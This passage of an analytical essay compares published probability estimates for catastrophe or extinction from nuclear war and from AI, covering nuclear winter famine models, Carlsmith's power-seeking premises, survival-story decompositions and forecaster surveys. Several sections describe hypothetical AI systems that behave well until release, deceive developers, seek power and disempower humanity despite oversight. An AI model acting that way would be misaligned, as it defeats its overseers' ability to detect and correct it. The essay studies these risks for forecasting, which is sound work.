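The results depend heavily on these assumptions. If countries shared food evenly across the world, ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing, everyone could survive the 47-million-tonne scenario, in which the table lists 2.5 billion people without food. Xia and colleagues also left out greenhouses, hardier crops and new kinds of food, all of which would help. But the famine could be worse than they estimate, because they also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, sudden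 frosts and the loss of pollinating insects. Most importantly, they assumed the amount of soot in each scenario. If Reisner's team is right about the fires, the scenario in the table's first row would not happen.

The largest scenario may also be too large. The National Academies propose 2,000 warheads as the figure for a major war, assuming each country would fire about half of its arsenal. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, a war of that size would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150, still enough to cause a famine that killed billions if trade stopped.

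Newer research has mostly added harms to the same scenarios. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate the rise in sunburn and skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer usually takes years to develop, so most of these deaths would be among people who had survived the famine.

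### Who would be left?

In the worst case in the table, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model still have food. That is roughly the world's population in the late nineteenth century, and far more than a species needs to survive.

The survivors would also be spread unevenly. All the National Academies' scenarios take place in the northern hemisphere, and the cooling would be worst at high northern latitudes. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, the food available falls by about 99% in the United States and Russia, but by about two-thirds in India. Australia does far better than most countries because wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and the simulated cooling does that crop little harm or even helps it. Many refugees would probably try to reach Australia and New Zealand. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also named people on isolated Pacific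 islands and in the Arctic tundra as possible survivors, since nobody would have a reason to attack them.

Unequal sharing would make the famine crueller but extinction less likely. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, the world could provide about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, even if nobody wasted food and people ate all the grain normally fed to animals. An adult needs about 1,145 even at complete rest. If the food were shared equally, everyone would eventually starve, but the same amount could keep a little over half of them alive at 1,911 kilocalories each.

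Stored food would help in the first year, and strict rationing could stretch it into the second. People could also grow seaweed and mushrooms, make sugar from wood, or raise protein-rich microbes on natural gas. These foods need little or no sunlight, but to feed billions, factories and farms would have to expand very quickly during a catastrophe. Feeding a few million people in a country that still had electricity would be much easier.

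Humans would die out only if every surviving group did. Suppose there were 100 isolated groups, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them did would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The weak point is the assumption that the risks are independent. If there were also a 1% chance of something that killed every group at once, such as an engineered disease, the total risk would be slightly above 1%, and the number of groups would hardly matter.

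Forecasters consider a nuclear catastrophe much more likely than human extinction from nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe before 2100, and a 0.074% chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing the second figure by the first gives around a 2% chance of extinction if such a catastrophe occurs. The same calculation gives around 7% for the tournament's nuclear experts. Both estimates are rough because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median forecaster's conditional probability. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

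### How could the survivors fail to recover?

Survivors would still have to rebuild, but most cities would be left standing, with their libraries, machines and trained people. By one estimate, the largest area any country could destroy in a first strike is 65,300 square kilometres, which is less than the area of Portugal and about 3.4% of the world's urban land.

Bostrom's challenge to name what would prevent recovery has a few possible answers. The cold could outlast the soot because cooled oceans take decades to warm again. The National Academies also mention the possibility that spreading ice and snow would reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold for much longer. Famine and mass migration could bring down governments and trade in countries that weren't bombed. A modern economy depends on parts and fuel from all over the world, so a region with enough food might still lose its industry.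 Its people would then have to rebuild without the most accessible coal and oil, which earlier generations have burned, although the ruins would contain plenty of refined metal. A smaller and poorer population would also be less able to withstand another disaster, whether natural or caused by biological weapons released during the war.

Each of these could delay recovery by generations. It is much harder to explain why any of them would prevent it permanently, since people could keep trying for thousands of years. Permanent collapse therefore seems unlikely, but this argument can't be checked against history, because there is no record of a global industrial civilisation collapsing and recovering.

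### Grilo's calculation

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, has tried to put numbers on the whole sequence. His estimate of the risk of extinction is among the lowest anyone has published. He multiplies three numbers:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 in ten billion a year

The 1.31% is the annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war. Grilo converted it from a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that put the chance of this happening before 2050 at 29%. The annual figure is close to the historical base rate.

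The 4.22% is the chance that, after at least one detonation, the world could no longer grow enough food. He ran a million simulated wars with varying numbers of warheads and targets. He gave equal weight to the Los Alamos estimates of soot per kiloton and those of the researchers who expect severe cooling, which differ by a factor of nearly 70. He counted food as insufficient above 84 million tonnes of soot, when people would get less than 1,911 kilocalories a day even if food were shared perfectly. He accepts that countries would not share perfectly, but he expects new farmland, food aid and better rationing to make up for the shortfall.

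The one in a million is the chance that humans would go extinct if food ran short. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of one in a million in an average year. This number does most of the work. A reader who thinks it too low can replace it and leave the other two alone:

| Chance of extinction if food runs short | Risk per year | Risk by 2100 |
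|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Grilo) | 5.5 in 10 billion | 1 in 24 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 100 million | 1 in 240,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 in a million | 1 in 2,400 |

Luke Oman, who co-authored a well-known 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction after 150 million tonnes of soot was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The middle row uses the upper figure. The bottom row is within a factor of two of the superforecasters' 0.074%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the next century, which covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, is not much higher. One number that nobody has measured can therefore explain almost all of the gap between Grilo and these forecasters.

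Grilo's reason for that number is weak. A species' average lifespan indicates its extinction risk in an ordinary year, not in a year when most of the world's crops fail. One critic pointed out that, by this reasoning, a famine would not change the risk for any other mammal. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a famine would raise their risk to the usual mammal level. But that level is itself an average over years that mostly had no planetary famine.

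He then lowered the result further by combining it with an estimate of 6.4 in 100 trillion a year, which he had derived from the death tolls of past wars. He used the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and got about 6 in a trillion. An ordinary average of the two would be nearly 50 times higher, because one tiny estimate lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average.

Critics objected that nobody can be so sure about an event this poorly understood. Even a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 would raise the figure to 1 in a million, which is Bostrom's point about hidden flaws. Grilo replied that complexity alone does not make an event likely, since the human body is complicated too, but nobody will grow to ten metres. This comparison supports his critics more than him, because doctors have measured enormous numbers of people and anatomy explains why a ten-metre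 person could not stand, whereas nobody has observed a large nuclear war. Grilo is right that his critics have not produced a detailed model with a much higher answer, but they don't need one to reject a figure in the trillionths.

Another critic agreed that Ord's figure was too high for extinction but thought Grilo was measuring the wrong thing. A war that destroyed Russia and the NATO countries would change who shapes the future, even if everyone else survived and rebuilt. It could end international cooperation, weaken liberal democracy, and leave a dictatorship to build the most powerful AI systems and make its rule permanent. Grilo guessed that the chance of nuclear war leading to such an outcome this century could be below one in 100 million, but he called the issue crucial and said it needed more research. His guess is hard to defend, because it would require either war or its political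 consequences to be extraordinarily unlikely. The critic's argument holds even if Reisner's team is right and no nuclear winter follows, because a war could still destroy the governments and industries of several great powers.

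## How does anyone arrive at a probability for AI catastrophe?

People who estimate the risk of nuclear war can use two bombings, a history of close calls, and computer models of smoke and crops. AI has no comparable record, because no system has yet been able to take control from humanity. Researchers have instead split the question into steps, looked for similar events in history, or asked people who work in the field. Each method's answer can depend heavily on an early choice, such as how many steps to list or whom to ask.

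### A chain of premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Since power helps with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goals could have a reason to seek control.

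Carlsmith set out six premises that would together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, which allowed him to multiply them. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

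| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
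| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that nobody would have strong reasons to build planning systems, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work. The third premise is the technical core of his argument. Developers select systems that perform well on tests, but they do not directly control or fully understand the goals a system ends up with. A system might behave well only until developers release it. Carlsmith still gave this premise only a 40% probability, because he expected testing to expose many problems and developers to watch for deception.

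The damage in the fourth premise would equal about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and prompt some corrections, but he thought the least cautious developers would continue anyway and put pressure on the rest.

The superforecasters considered the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. They expected people to build systems that are hard to make safe, and then to contain the damage. As Carlsmith points out, their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral judgement about whether a future run by machines would be bad. Replacing it with his 95% raises the product of their six medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. When Good Judgment asked them directly for the chance that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, five times the original product.

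In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He had never treated the 5% as firm. His estimate had moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and putting low or high values into every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also had general doubts, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

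### Does multiplying many steps hide the danger?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. After he had passed the first four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

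In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate what he considers a common way to make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so adding stages shrinks the product. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Most importantly, they fail to imagine how much success at an early stage should change their view of the later ones.

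An invented example shows how large that last error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will be careless about AI. If they are careless, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Each step viewed alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The real chance that all six happen is about 27%, because carelessness makes every step likely. Someone who correctly estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened would give the first step 50% and the last almost 90%.

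Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that anyone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 64 with six steps and near 1 in 8 with three, whatever the subject, and notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more steps. He got 77% from three premises, which he put at 85%, 95% and 95%, and 69% from all six.

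Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately chose numbers that would agree with the longer version. His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that lightning strikes a man while a shark is eating him, shortly after he wins the lottery, is tiny, and multiplying the probabilities is the right way to show that. An AI catastrophe requires at least that powerful AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to make it safe.

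Soares responded that survival can also be written as a chain of conditions. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected, correctly, that people might survive without one of the three, but a catastrophe might also happen without one of his six conditions.

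Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound because, for example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He suggests adding a percentage point or two. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI or a misaligned system causes harm without seeking power.

Adding up many routes to disaster can also bias an estimate upward, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-looking 5%, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, that chance is just under 10%.

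The number of steps explains only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. People also disagree about what will happen, most of all about the fifth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 5%, Carlsmith 40% and Soares 95%. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to wipe out humanity, so a useful warning may never come. If one did, he expects governments to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the lessons of COVID-19.

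Carlsmith imagines an AI that kills 50 million people before governments stop it by shutting down the internet. He expects that research bans would follow, and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change policy, but thought an AI was unlikely to do that much damage and still be stoppable. Both positions are coherent, and people's response to smaller accidents is only limited evidence about how they would respond to one that large.

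### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They find four main possibilities. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might prevent them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

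P(destruction) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(bad goals | neither) × P(oversight fails | none of the others works)

The three philosophers illustrate this with imaginary people who have different expectations. The middle columns below give the chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imaginary forecaster | Barrier | Ban | Goals | Oversight | Destruction |
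|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the person in the third row, the chance that all four safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they put that person's probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75^4 is 0.316. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that ratio applies to destruction. The two survival estimates, 99.99% and 34%, differ only about threefold.

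Cappelen and colleagues argue from such figures that the danger is at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a barrier or a ban will keep AI from becoming powerful enough. That person must also be more than 75% confident that good goals or oversight would save humanity if powerful AI arrived anyway, or the total risk will not fall below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone has good grounds for so much confidence. Competition between countries makes a worldwide ban hard to agree on and even harder to maintain. People and machines may want the same resources, and every method of oversight depends on something that can fail, such as an operator who gets tired or an off switch that breaks.

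This approach is useful because it makes optimists explain what they are relying on. But it still has the problem with multiplication, because destruction requires every safeguard to fail. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, the estimate drops from 6.25% to about 3%. The failures may also be linked. A race between countries could both prevent a ban and make oversight careless, and ignoring such links makes the estimate too low.

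Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, so their results are also not forecasts for this century. Their case against oversight depends partly on this long period, because small risks accumulate. An annual risk of 0.1% gives a total of 7% by 2100, but 63% over a thousand years. They also define destruction differently. Their definition includes deliberate misuse of AI and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not one in which machines merely hold political power.

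### Looking for comparable events

Forecasters usually start from a base rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find one for a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No such catastrophe has happened, so he collected events that resemble it in some respect. The figures below are his starting points for extinction risk over 50 years.

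| Comparison | What he counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
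| Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and similar threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

Someone who compares AI with the arrival of humans therefore starts with a probability more than a thousand times higher than someone who compares it with asteroids. The estimate also depends on the kind of average used. For the species comparison, the weighted geometric mean is only 0.5%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary average. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

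The figure for inventions depends heavily on how many inventions go on the list, even though it looks the most like a measurement. Nobody can say, for example, whether gunpowder, dynamite and the machine gun should count as one invention or three. He used the Jeffreys prior, which also gave 28% for a nuclear war by 2100. If none of n inventions has caused extinction, the prior gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will. A list of 81 threatening inventions yields 0.6% and a list of seven yields 6%, which are close to the two ends of his range.

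The other comparisons have weaknesses. Unlike an AI, an asteroid can't plan or be patched. The species comparison fits the worry better, because many large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But Carlsmith, who takes that worry seriously, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how AI develops.

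Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts the criticism but thinks the exercise still shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Few of his reference classes support a probability of extinction above one half, and most don't support dismissing the risk as absurd. His average estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control were much higher than those for extinction, at about 16–26%. He expects existential risk to lie between the two sets of figures.

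Forecasters can combine comparisons like these with a chain of premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in which users enter their own probabilities and explicitly choose how much weight to give each method. The median result among the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report was 9.15%. A user who gave that figure three times the weight of a comparison implying 1% would get a combined estimate of about 7%.

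### Asking AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023, its 2,778 respondents answered differently worded versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. For the version about the next 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

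Another 1,321 people answered a version with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median was also 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Perhaps respondents think nearly all the danger falls within the next century. They may also be reporting a general level of worry instead of calculating a probability, so the time limit would hardly affect their answers.

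AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, argues that the result does not depend on one odd question. Its *FAQ* reports that every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. Three of the four versions of these questions had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. Many respondents gave estimates well above 5%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

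These answers show that concern is common among people who build AI. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because being good at building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects on society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Pessimists can conclude that these experts would worry more if they had read the arguments, though sceptics can answer that the people who have read them closely are mostly those who found them convincing from the start.

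The choice of respondents can affect a survey's result more than anything else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group, loosely characterises them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

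The self-selected Harvard audience of 2026, whose mean answer was 50.5%, answered nearly the same question as Grace's 1,321 researchers. The organisers had added words about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank for a number. AI had also improved a great deal between the two surveys. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the audience, the wording or the extra years.

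### How soon could it happen?

Most of these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, when forecasters generally expected to have decades to prepare. If AI able to threaten humanity arrives in 2090, most of the century will be free of this danger, but if it arrives in 2028, a forecast for the century depends largely on the next few years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts and superforecasters repeatedly since 2025, asked them about AGI in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on the market would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the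 panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed.

If that happened, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Three years earlier, Good Judgment's superforecasters had given only a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. The two groups used different definitions, but the expected date seems to have moved much closer.

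It may still be too late. The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

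The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described much faster change. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027. The scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the faster research produces better AI.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own development in this way. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which used as many as 10,000 AI agents. But he argues that current systems pursue targets that people set for them, and he asks what target could have led from Newton's physics to general relativity. He compares self-improving AI to artificial life. Chemists can make many of a cell's parts, but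 they have not assembled a set that sustains itself.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees and predicts that within a few years AI will surpass people at every part of mathematics, including new conjectures and definitions. Even if Klainerman is right, his argument counts mainly against a runaway acceleration. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to outperform people only at some tasks that confer power, and it doesn't require AI to devise a new theory of physics. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of systems with only human-level ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons.

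An earlier date for AGI by itself adds little to the risk for the whole century. If AGI brought a 10% risk whenever it arrived, raising its chance of arriving before 2100 from 80% to 95% would raise the total risk only from 8% to 9.5%. An earlier date matters much more if it makes AGI more dangerous by giving researchers and governments less time to prepare. The following figures are invented, except that the slow timeline roughly matches LEAP's totals for 2050 and 2100.

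| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Chance on slow timeline | Chance on fast timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| 2030–2050 | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| 2050–2100 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Not before 2100 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Total risk | | 9% | 22% |

AGI that arrives before 2030 accounts for about a sixth of the total risk on the slow timeline and about four-fifths on the fast one.

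Similarly, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to about 10% if his first two premises are now certain and his other four numbers stay the same. His 40% for the third premise should probably rise too, because when he chose it he noted that researchers might have 50 years to make progress. Raising it to 60% would bring the result to about 15%. Soares gives time even more weight, since most of his hope for survival came from the chance that AGI would take longer than he expected.

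On the other hand, the sooner dangerous AI arrives, the more it will probably resemble systems people can already study, so tests on today's models would reveal more about it. Whether that should lower the estimate depends on the results.

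## What do people say when asked about both dangers?

Most of the estimates so far cover only one of the two dangers. Carlsmith gave no number for nuclear war, and Grilo's calculation left out AI. A ranking is more trustworthy when the same people judge both dangers under the same definition. Someone who tends to estimate too high will probably do so for both, and much of that error cancels in the ratio.

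Few people have published probability estimates for both dangers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports those of participants at a conference in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his in *The Precipice* in 2020. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes a pair from a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT). The table below also includes the researcher Ben Garfinkel and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who compared the dangers without giving a number for each. It includes LEAP's AI experts as well, though their 2026 survey had no separate question about nuclear war.

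| Who and when | Outcome | By | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | At least 1 million dead | 2100 | 30% | 10% |
| Conference participants, 2008 | At least 1 billion dead | 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 1% | 5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | 2115 | 0.005% | 0–10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% | 10% |
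| Garfinkel, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next century | Probably under 0.1% | 0.1–1% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
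| LeCun, quoted in 2026 | "Doom" against "nuclear Holocaust" | Not stated | More likely | Much less likely |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Not asked | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Not asked | 10% |

Nuclear war comes first in most of the rows that count millions or billions of deaths, but AI comes first in nearly all the rows about extinction or permanent ruin. The rows are less independent than they look. Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length, and Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong, Ord and Garfinkel all worked at the same Oxford institute. The XPT and LEAP questions cover any catastrophe that AI causes, whether or not the system is misaligned.

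### The conference of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. For nuclear war, the median answer was 30% for a million deaths, 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction. For "superintelligent AI", the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%.

A billion people was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, close to the threshold for a global catastrophe that most forecasters use today. Dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of a billion deaths gives 10% for nuclear war and 100% for AI. The equal medians for AI suggest that many participants thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, while they expected most people to survive even a terrible nuclear war. Few participants can have thought that extinction was certain in an AI disaster of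 that size.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, and if some of those meant zero, the medians would be too high. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. They gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as AI, though nanotechnology gets much less attention now. Both technologies were hypothetical in 2008, and nobody could test a guess about either.

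### Ord's hundredfold gap

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Because he was estimating existential catastrophe, his AI figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some later writers mistake his estimates for estimates of extinction alone. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates his 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100.

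Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. If he rounded each to the nearest power of ten, his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war could be anything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, and his 1 in 10 for AI anything from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 3. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but AI would still be between 10 and 1,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

Ord's low nuclear figure reflects doubts about what a war would do more than confidence that there won't be one. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction. He also didn't know of a solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good.

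By then he thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation had withdrawn from the field after supplying about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. He also expected arsenals to grow. Larger arsenals would weaken his reason for a low figure, but military stockpiles grew by only about 1% in the year to January 2026, far too little to change the argument about extinction.

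Ord thought the changes in AI were mixed. Governments were finally paying attention, but the largest technology companies had begun to race. He was somewhat reassured by the move from game-playing systems to language models, which were not inherently agents, had learned from a vast amount of writing about human values, and might level off near the abilities of the people who wrote it. That is less reassuring in late 2026, because developers have turned language models into agents, including those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The models still have their knowledge of human values, but Ord noted that the difficulty was now to make them care about those values.

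He did not publish new numbers. The old ones were so heavily rounded, he said, that none had moved very far.

### Which danger came first in the 2022 tournament?

The XPT is the best source for a direct comparison, because 88 superforecasters answered the same questions about both dangers. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers rewarded persuasive written reasons as well as forecasts, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's mind.

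These are the median forecasts at the end:

| Who | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear catastrophe | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
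| AI experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear extinction | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI experts | AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" and "extinction" have the meanings given in the first table, so a permanent loss of control without mass deaths counts as neither.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, rounds those last two ratios to an order of magnitude and says that Ord and the superforecasters agree about them. But Ord's own ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100. He puts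 the nuclear risk at 0.1%, close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his figure for AI is 26 times theirs, partly because his definition is broader.

The dates matter so much because the superforecasters treated nuclear war as a fairly steady hazard but expected the AI hazard to jump about thirtyfold after the 2020s. If each forecast is spread evenly over the years it covers, the chance they gave a nuclear catastrophe is roughly 0.06% a year up to 2030, 0.07% a year from then to 2050, and 0.04% a year for the rest of the century. For an AI catastrophe, the figures are about 0.001%, 0.036% and 0.028%.

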